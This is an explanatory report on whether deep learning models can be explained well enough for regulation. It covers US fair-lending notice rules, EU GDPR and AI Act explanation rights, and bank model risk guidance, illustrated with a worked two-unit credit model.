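# Can deep learning models be explained well enough for finance and healthcare regulation, and what may change by 2031?

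## What does it mean to explain a deep learning model?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Deep learning models can read X-rays, flag suspicious card payments and answer questions in ordinary language. In finance and healthcare, they affect people who may have a right to reasons, such as a rejected loan applicant or a patient whose scan a model marked as abnormal. Doctors, loan officers, auditors and supervisors want reasons too. Whether anyone can give them depends on how the model works and on what counts as an explanation.

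### From a single unit to a deep network

The smallest working part of such a model is a unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. One common function turns any negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums alone. A unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, then gives

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

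where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is the constant. A layer is a set of units that work on the same inputs, each with its own weights. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and a deep network is a model with many layers between the input and the final output. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks it, and repeats this a great many times.

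The non-linear function makes depth useful, but it also makes deep networks hard to explain. Without it, each layer would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. A single weighted sum is easy to explain. If the weight on income is two points per £10,000, every applicant gains two points from an extra £10,000, and the lender can tell them so.

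Even in a model with only two units, the weights alone don't show how much an input affects the score. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and debt, both counted in tens of thousands of pounds. The first unit computes A = max(0, income − 2 × debt + 2), the second computes B = max(0, debt − income), and the score is 2A − 3B. The lender approves anyone who scores 2 or more. An applicant with £30,000 of income and £20,000 of debt has A = 1 and B = 0, scores 2, and gets the loan. Another £10,000 of income would add two points. An applicant with the same income but £40,000 of debt has A = 0 and B = 1, and scores −3. Here the first extra £10,000 of income adds three points and the next £10,000 adds nothing. The weights are the same for both applicants, but the effect of extra income depends on which units are at zero, and that depends on all the inputs together.

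A person can work through two units by hand, but real networks have at least thousands of weights, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. The numbers in the inner layers also have no names, because training favors any combination of inputs that reduces the error, whether or not it matches an idea people have a word for. In an X-ray model even the inputs don't help, since each is the brightness of one pixel. A lender or hospital could disclose its model completely by publishing all the weights, but almost nobody could understand the model from them. A deep network is a black box in the sense that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with the code and weights.

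Expertise is only a limited help in understanding a model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites an estimate that people can keep track of only about seven rules at once. It also points out that even when a developer publishes a language model's weights, it is hard to assess the model's future behaviour or the limits of its abilities. Language models usually pick each next word by a random draw from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers, and an explanation of one may not fit the next.

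### Explainability and interpretability

Policy documents mostly use "explainability" and academic papers mostly use "interpretability", often for the same thing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues separate the two, and the later sections follow their usage. Explainability is the extent to which a person can be told why a model produced a given output, such as a recommendation to accept an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at the output. If people can interpret a model, they can also explain it, but they may be able to describe its behaviour and give reasons for an output without being able to trace the computation.

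The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the terms "explainability" and "interpretability" nearly the other way round, which can confuse readers who move between documents. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns how a system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. NIST is revising the framework that contains these definitions.

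In 2025 European banking supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice. Most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some said they could name the risk factors behind an output but could not describe the detailed decision process, which in the Bank for International Settlements' terms is a degree of explainability without interpretability. The ECB did not assess these claims.

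The question "is this model explainable?" therefore rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor's answer to be closer to "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the context and who is asking.

### Kinds of explanation

Inherently interpretable models need no separate explanation because their own structure is simple or constrained enough to serve as one. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions (is the debt above £25,000? has the applicant missed a payment this year?), and a reader can trace a case from the first question to the outcome. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values read off the curves, so a reader can inspect the effect of each input separately.

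A black box needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. For example, it might attribute a loan refusal mostly to debt and slightly to income. SHAP and LIME are widely used feature attribution methods. Another form is the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision.

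A counterfactual can tell the refused applicant in the two-unit example what would have changed the decision, but more than one answer can be true. The lender could truthfully write "we would have approved you if your debt had been £20,000" or "we would have approved you if your income had been £70,000", and these give quite different advice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define the counterfactual by the smallest change that would alter the result. That definition favours the debt explanation here, but only if cutting debt by a pound is about as easy as raising income by a pound, and the model contains no information about that.

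Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular applicant was refused. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. In the two-unit model, for example, more debt never raises the score and more income never lowers it, whoever the applicant is. Such global facts are much harder to establish for a large network. Collecting local explanations may not be enough, because what is true of the cases examined may not hold for a wider population.

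### Faithful and merely convincing

People naturally judge an explanation by its plausibility, which is whether it makes sense to them. But a plausible explanation can lack faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of an invented program that processes text and highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use the program will make better decisions because they will learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have no connection to how the program reached any answer.

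So neither users' approval of an explanation nor an improvement in their work is evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable should be tested before anyone relies on it.

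A credit applicant who receives a convincing but unfaithful reason may spend a year paying down a debt that barely affected the score. A validator who accepts such a reason may approve a model that relies on a factor it should not use.

An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so demanding perfect faithfulness would not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method's explanations to diverge from the model on some inputs. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, and for which models and cases. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that. Because they cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, they rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

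### Three people who need explanations

Three kinds of recipient of an explanation matter for the law and the evidence. The person affected is the applicant or patient. The professional is the loan officer or doctor who uses the model's output. The validator or supervisor checks the model itself, either within the firm but independently of its developers, or for a public authority.

Take the refused applicant again, with £30,000 of income and £40,000 of debt. What this person needs is a short and accurate reason in ordinary words, ideally one that they can act on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit laypeople better than technical accounts. The loan officer has a different problem, which is whether to go along with the refusal. If the applicant repaid half the debt last week and the file is out of date, an officer who can see that debt drove the score knows to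 correct the figure and run the model again. (There may be no such officer. The banks in the ECB workshops mostly used AI to support human decisions on credit, but sometimes automated small retail loans, and in some cases the human's role went no further than explaining the decision to a customer who asked.)

A validator can do little with either of these explanations, because they cover a single refusal among perhaps hundreds of thousands of cases. The validator needs to know whether the score falls as debt rises across the whole range of applicants, how the model treats types of applicant that were rare in its training data, and whether a seemingly neutral input is acting as a proxy for sex or ethnicity.

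When a deep network marks a chest X-ray as probable pneumonia, the radiologist and the patient need different explanations. The radiologist is trained to read the image, so it may be enough to see which region most influenced the output and compare that with their own reading. A heat map, which colours each part of the image by its contribution to the output, is meant to show this. The patient would learn very little from a heat map. They are more likely to want to know what the doctor suspects, how often the software is wrong, whether a person has checked the result, and what happens next.

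The validator of the X-ray model has to check whether it relies on shortcuts. Suppose the sickest patients in the training data were X-rayed on a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. A network could score well by detecting the mark. A heat map that highlights the corner of one image would be a useful warning. But if the heat map for one patient highlights the lung, the network could still be using the mark in other patients' images. The validator needs results across many patients, machines and hospitals to rule this out.

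The same model can therefore be explainable to a radiologist but not to a patient, and a model's documentation can satisfy a financial supervisor while telling an applicant nothing useful. NIST advises fitting descriptions of a system to the user's role, knowledge and skill. Regulation has been slower to do this, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that most existing requirements on financial firms do not distinguish between audiences.

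### Deep networks and tree ensembles

Much of the machine learning in lending is not deep learning. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks in the European workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring, and that neural networks appeared mainly in fraud detection. None of the banks reported using generative AI to score credit. The sample is small, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it, but a broader survey shows a similar pattern. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covers 118 firms, gradient boosting, a tree-based method, accounts for 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformers, the deep networks behind most language models, come second with 10%. Those figures cover insurance, payments and internal operations as well as lending, and the share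 of deep networks may well have grown since 2024.

These tree-based models are usually ensembles, which combine many trees into one prediction. Gradient boosting builds the trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A random forest trains its trees on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions. A person can read any one of the trees, but several hundred together form a black box. In a boosted credit model, for example, income may appear in most of the trees, with a different cut-off each time and in combination with different other questions, and the applicant's score is the sum of all their outputs.

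A tree ensemble is a different sort of black box from a deep network. Every question in its trees refers to a named input, such as income or missed payments, whereas the inner layers of a network work with quantities that have no names. Tree ensembles suit tables of named inputs, which is mostly what a loan file is. Reading an X-ray, which is a grid of pixels, calls for a deep network.

The same post hoc methods serve both kinds of model, because SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can all work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of firms already using AI applied some explainability method. The most common were feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs (72%), and SHAP (64%). But a method that works well on a boosted credit model with twenty named inputs may still fail on a network that reads a million pixels, and one that fails on images may still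 work on loan files. Each finding in the following sections therefore includes the kind of model tested.

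## What must a lender tell someone it turns down?

Under American law, a consumer who is turned down by a lender is entitled to the main reasons, whether a person, a points table or a deep network made the decision. European law focuses mostly on automated processing. An applicant scored by a computer can ask how the scoring worked and can usually contest the result. Neither system exempts models that are hard to explain, but they differ in how much the lender must disclose and what the applicant can do with that information.

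### The American duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and several other grounds, along with a duty to give reasons for a refusal. Congress intended this duty to deter discrimination by lenders, who would know they had to explain a refusal, and to help applicants improve a poor credit record or point out a mistake. The detailed rules are in Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has had the main responsibility for it since 2011.

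The duty covers "adverse action", which includes turning down an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The adverse action notice can contain the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B requires the lender to state its principal reasons and to be specific. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

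The CFPB's official commentary on this part of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives most of the practical detail. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relied on a credit score must take the reasons from the factors in the score. It must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant would not see why it matters. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the bureau considers more than four unlikely to help.

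The lender can name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A US lender that used the two-unit model from the previous section could probably satisfy the rule by writing "amount of debt". The applicant would not learn that halving the debt would have led to approval.

Many lenders combine a model with human judgement. Under the commentary, the reasons they give must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender takes the reasons from the score. If the application passed scoring but a loan officer turned it down, the reasons come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had used the same factors. If the score fell in a grey band between approval and refusal and an officer then refused the application,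 the lender has to draw on both stages. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy has to give the bankruptcy as the reason.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a consumer's credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one is the number of credit inquiries). Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they may not be the reasons the lender refused the loan.

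### Turning a score into reasons

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up:

score = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Here s₁ might be the points for income and s₂ the points for debt. To choose the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a group of other applicants:

shortfall on a factor = group's average points − applicant's points

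The lender gives as its reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of a comparison group. The commentary lets the lender use either applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. The choice can change the reasons for the same refusal, because comparing with the first group shows where the applicant fell short of what was just good enough, while comparing with the second shows where the applicant was weaker than usual. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

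This procedure does not carry over directly to a deep network, which does not assign points to separate factors. In the two-unit model, both units combine income and debt, and no part of the refused applicant's score of −3 is due to debt alone. The lender first has to divide the score among the inputs with a feature attribution method such as SHAP, and there is more than one defensible way to do this. Tree ensembles present the same problem.

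The commentary has no guidance on that step. A lender whose model doesn't assign points can hardly show that its results are "substantially similar" to a comparison of points. It must still meet the general requirement that its reasons accurately describe the factors the model used, which comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations.

### Two circulars on complex models

The CFPB first applied these rules to black-box models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It held that the duty is the same whatever technology a lender uses. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a denial, and the model's opacity is no defense. A footnote adds that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable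 models. The circular did not ban deep networks or SHAP, but it put the burden on lenders to show that their reasons were accurate.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the wording of notices. Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons for refusal, and the official commentary already barred lenders from ticking the closest one if none was accurate. The circular added examples for models that use unusual data. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that profession affects future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

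The shopping example had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines based on behaviour that included spending at pawn shops and night clubs. The bureau also argued that precise wording matters all the more because lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted. An applicant may therefore be told only the factor's name, and has to rely on it being accurate.

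The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other guidance documents. Acting director Russell Vought gave three reasons in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. And in its view nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were generally not binding. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", because the bureau is still reviewing the documents. In the meantime, it does not intend to prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from them.

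The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that the withdrawal is a pause, not a rejection of the documents' content (NCLC, 2025). It points out that ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary are unchanged, and that the bureau cannot easily withdraw rules that went through public consultation. That reading seems right for the two circulars. In the withdrawal notice, the bureau says that past guidance in general strayed from the law, and it criticises a few opinions on other subjects, but it doesn't argue against its earlier reasoning on adverse action notices.

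Most of the circulars' reasoning came from the regulation and commentary. A lender that sends out inaccurate reasons still breaks the law, however complex its model. But lenders no longer have an official statement that they must validate post hoc explanations, or official examples of reasons that are too vague. A court can still find the circulars persuasive. Like the bureau, state attorneys general, banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission have powers over lenders, and ECOA allows applicants to sue.

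### The 2026 rule on discrimination

Regulation B also used to recognise disparate impact, under the name "effects test". A lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, removed this test. Under the new commentary, ECOA prohibits neutral criteria only when they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and are designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people on that basis.

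The bureau reads ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics as not covering the effects of a neutral policy. It notes that the old rule rested on congressional reports from the 1970s, not on the text of the Act. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will start taking race or sex into account when setting policies. NCLC replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court had already derived an effects test from employment law in 1971, and that Congress had that decision in mind when it extended ECOA in 1976. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received on its proposal opposed it.

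Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The law firm Cooley warns in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and state laws.

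The rule did not change the section on adverse action notices, but it affects what a notice can achieve. Suppose a neural network rejects an applicant mainly because of the college they attended. A notice that gives "college attended" as the reason would be accurate, but the applicant could not tell from it whether that factor disadvantages Black applicants as a group. Finding that out requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, and federal credit law now gives lenders less reason to do so.

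The college example is close to a real case. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that the company's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, that the company had not tested its models for such effects, and that it gave inaccurate reasons in its refusal notices. No court ruled on these allegations. The settlement came two months after the federal bureau withdrew its circulars, and states may well become the more active enforcers. Some are also writing new rules. Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions, is due to start on 1 January 2027.

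### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has general rules on automated decisions that also apply to lending. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

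Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person subject to such a decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Scholars argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding. Two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have since settled much of the argument.

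The first ruling, SCHUFA (C-634/21), dates from December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells that score to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA for information about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

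The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand the information from SCHUFA, and the lender would usually not have it. The judgment did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so it is still uncertain how much independent judgement by a loan officer would take a case outside Article 22.

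### What the Court requires in an explanation

The second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), came in February 2025 and concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed the customer's credit automatically and found the customer's finances inadequate. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The authority responsible for enforcing that ruling declined to act, saying the company had already told the customer enough. The customer went back to court, and the judge asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

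The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the customer understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, so a lender could not comply by publishing its network's weights. A company must still explain the result when its model is complex, which is close to the position the CFPB took in its 2022 circular.

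The Court also suggested that a company might adequately explain a decision by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not make counterfactuals compulsory, and it left the national court to decide whether one would be enough in the case at hand. It also insisted that the explanation cover the principles "actually applied", so a convincing but untrue account of the model is not enough.

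Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would endanger a business secret. The Court rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. American lenders seldom face this conflict over their notices, because naming a factor without its weight reveals little about the scoring model.

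### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 18 by having an officer approve the result. Because this is a directive, lenders have to follow the national laws that implement it.

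Under Article 18, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which has three parts. The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can then give their own point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment involved automated processing, the lender must also tell the consumer that it did, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

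For a refused consumer, this is probably the most useful of the European provisions, because the explanation comes from the lender that made the decision and the same article gives the consumer a way to use it. However, the directive does not cover mortgages or business loans, even to sole traders, and it generally does not cover loans above €100,000. Article 18 also does not say how much detail makes an explanation comprehensible. Courts may well look to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment on this, since both texts refer to the logic involved.

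### Does Article 86 of the AI Act cover credit scoring?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

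Article 86 seems to cover a refused loan, but its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the right. Lawyers disagree about how much that leaves for credit. One view is that it leaves very little, because a consumer who can already get an explanation from the lender does not need a second right to one. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the GDPR has provided an explanation of fully automated decisions, and the Consumer Credit Directive now provides one where a person was also involved.

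The other view is that the paragraph excludes Article 86 only "to the extent" that another law provides the same right, so the rights have to be compared. The GDPR covers the logic a company used to process personal data, the Consumer Credit Directive covers the assessment of creditworthiness, and Article 86 covers the whole decision, including reasons that did not come from the model. If an officer refuses a loan partly because of a low score and partly because the bank has stopped lending to restaurants, only Article 86 clearly requires the bank to explain how the two reasons combined.

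The second view is stronger for loans outside the Consumer Credit Directive. The AI Act's list refers to "natural persons", which includes a plumber who applies for a business loan as a sole trader. The directive does not cover that loan, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply either if an officer weighs the score along with other evidence and makes a real decision. There is a similar gap for mortgages, because the EU's separate mortgage directive requires a lender to tell the consumer about a rejection and any automated processing behind it, but not to explain the assessment. Article 86 therefore probably covers credit scoring, mainly in these gaps, and may add little for an ordinary consumer loan.

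It will not apply to every deep network a bank uses, because the list of high-risk systems excludes those that detect financial fraud. The banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops used neural networks mainly for fraud detection.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so refused borrowers will probably get little use from it before December 2027.

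### Reasons in America, grounds to contest in Europe

| Rule | When it applies | What the applicant can obtain | What the applicant can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Any refusal of consumer credit, by a person or a model | The specific principal reasons, without how or why they counted | Reapply, correct errors or sue over a defective notice; no right to a review |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Usually obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
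| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | A comprehensible explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision | Put their view and request a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 (expected from December 2027) | Decisions based on a high-risk system, where no other EU law gives the right | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | No right to a review under this article |

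The American rule is easier for applicants to use. The lender has to contact them and either give its reasons or offer to give them, whereas applicants in Europe have to know that they can ask for an explanation and then ask for it. The American rule also applies whether or not a computer was involved. But it requires little detail in the reasons. The notice to the refused applicant in the two-unit example could list just "amount of debt" and "income" and still comply, as long as those were the principal reasons.

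A European lender would have to say enough for the same applicant to judge whether to object. It might explain that the model compares debt with income, that debt above income counts heavily against an applicant, and that the lender would have approved the loan if the debt had been half as large. An applicant who had already repaid half could then ask a person to review the case. None of the European rules described here requires the lender to show that its policy of refusing people with that much debt is reasonable, but an applicant who understands the policy is better able to argue that it isn't.

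All of these rules require explainability rather than interpretability, as the previous section defines them, and the explanation must be accurate. A lender can test a counterfactual about an applicant's debt by changing the debt figure and running the model again. It has no equally simple way to test a statement that debt was the principal reason for the denial, which is the kind of statement American law requires.

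## What must a bank show its supervisor about a model?

While a loan applicant wants to know why a model refused one loan, a supervisor wants to know whether the bank has good grounds for relying on the model at all. The bank answers with a statement of what the model is for, test results, an independent reviewer's report and a record of how the model has performed in use. The work behind these documents is called model risk management, and much of it assumes that someone at the bank understands the model.

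*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was the main American account of this work for fifteen years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve, and bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's reference, SR 11-7. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The steps are largely the same in both, but the 2011 text describes them more fully.

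### From development to monitoring

Development starts with a statement of purpose, because even a sound model can do harm if a bank misuses it, for instance by applying a credit card model to mortgages. The developers then document the model's design, theory and logic, show that the data suit it, and test it over a range of inputs that includes extreme values. For a scorecard, the theory can be simply that people with a lot of debt for their income default more often, so debt should lower the score. The developers of a deep network don't choose such relationships, because they emerge from training. The developers can justify their choice of data and type of network, but they need to do further work to find out how debt affects the network's output.

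Under the 2011 guidance, the documentation should let people unfamiliar with the model understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions, which comes close to requiring interpretability. A reader given a bank's full description of a network's layers, training and test results would know how the developers built it and how well it predicts, but not how it turns a loan file into a score.

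The bank should then have the model validated, generally by people who neither built it nor use it and who have no stake in whether it passes. The validators need the expertise to challenge the developers and the authority to have their objections acted on. If they find serious flaws, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits.

The validators first assess conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of the model's design and construction. One of their tools is sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs and check that the output moves as they expect. Suppose a validator tests the two-unit model from the first section on the refused applicant with £30,000 of income and £40,000 of debt. As the validator raises the income in steps of £10,000, the score rises by three points on the first step, stays flat for two steps, and then rises by two points a step.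 The validator should ask why the rise from £40,000 to £60,000 makes no difference. The developer can answer that both units are at zero over that range, and the two can discuss whether this is sensible in lending. If the model has a million weights, the developer can confirm that the flat stretch exists but may be unable to say what produces it or where else it occurs.

Outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what actually happened, requires the least understanding of the model. In back-testing, the bank makes this comparison for a period whose data the developers did not use. If a network predicts that 4% of a group will default and about 4% do, the bank has some evidence that the predictions are accurate, even if it doesn't know how the network made them. But if 9% default, the bank has to work out whether the model omits an important factor, combines factors wrongly or was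 wrong by chance, and that requires understanding the model. Back-testing is also slow, because loans can take years to default. And a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

After launch, the bank monitors whether the inputs are still accurate, whether the market or the customers have changed, and how the model compares with alternatives. It also tracks cases where staff override the model's output. If loan officers often override a model and turn out to be right, the bank probably needs to revise it. Officers need some idea of which factors the model used to override it sensibly.

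### What changed in April 2026

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. The OCC bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
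|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally not the model's developers or users | Independent enough to be objective; the rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate" |
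| Conceptual soundness | Theory and design, with comparison to alternatives | Theory for some models, other assessments for others |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if the bank has significant exposure to model risk, because its models are numerous and complex or because it does more than traditional community banking. The guidance would probably be relevant to a $5 billion bank that uses a neural network to approve most of its loans.

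The guidance also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism is a formal finding that the bank has something to fix. A footnote still lets supervisors act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for failing to document why its network is sound. The examiner would have to argue that the gap made the bank's lending unsafe or broke a law, which is harder to show.

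The change may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests. The 2011 document was also only guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was in effect a rule. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites that history to warn banks that examiners will keep asking questions. But the new text mostly describes "sound practice" instead of telling banks what they "should" do, as the 2011 text did on almost every page, and a bank that wants to do less can now cite a sentence in the guidance to support its position.

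### A deep credit model under the new guidance

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative models produce text, images or other content, and agentic models carry out tasks by themselves. The guidance still applies to other AI models, such as a neural network that estimates the probability of default from an applicant's file.

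The most important change for such a network is in the passage on conceptual soundness. It says that evaluating a model's theory may be important in some cases, but that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical for other models". Under the 2011 text, it was unclear how a bank should show that a network was sound, since no bank could show that economic theory supports each of the network's weights. A bank can now offer a SHAP ranking of the inputs, or a comparison with its old scorecard, as evidence.

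The two options are far from equivalent, though. Suppose a bank runs the same applicants through its network and its scorecard, and the two agree on 95% of them. The network can only improve on the scorecard for the other 5%, and the comparison doesn't show whether the network is right about them. Agreement also proves little if the developers built both models from the same flawed data. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve warned banks not to take false comfort from a good match with a benchmark. The new guidance does not repeat the warning, and read literally it would let a bank rely on benchmarking without explaining the network at all.

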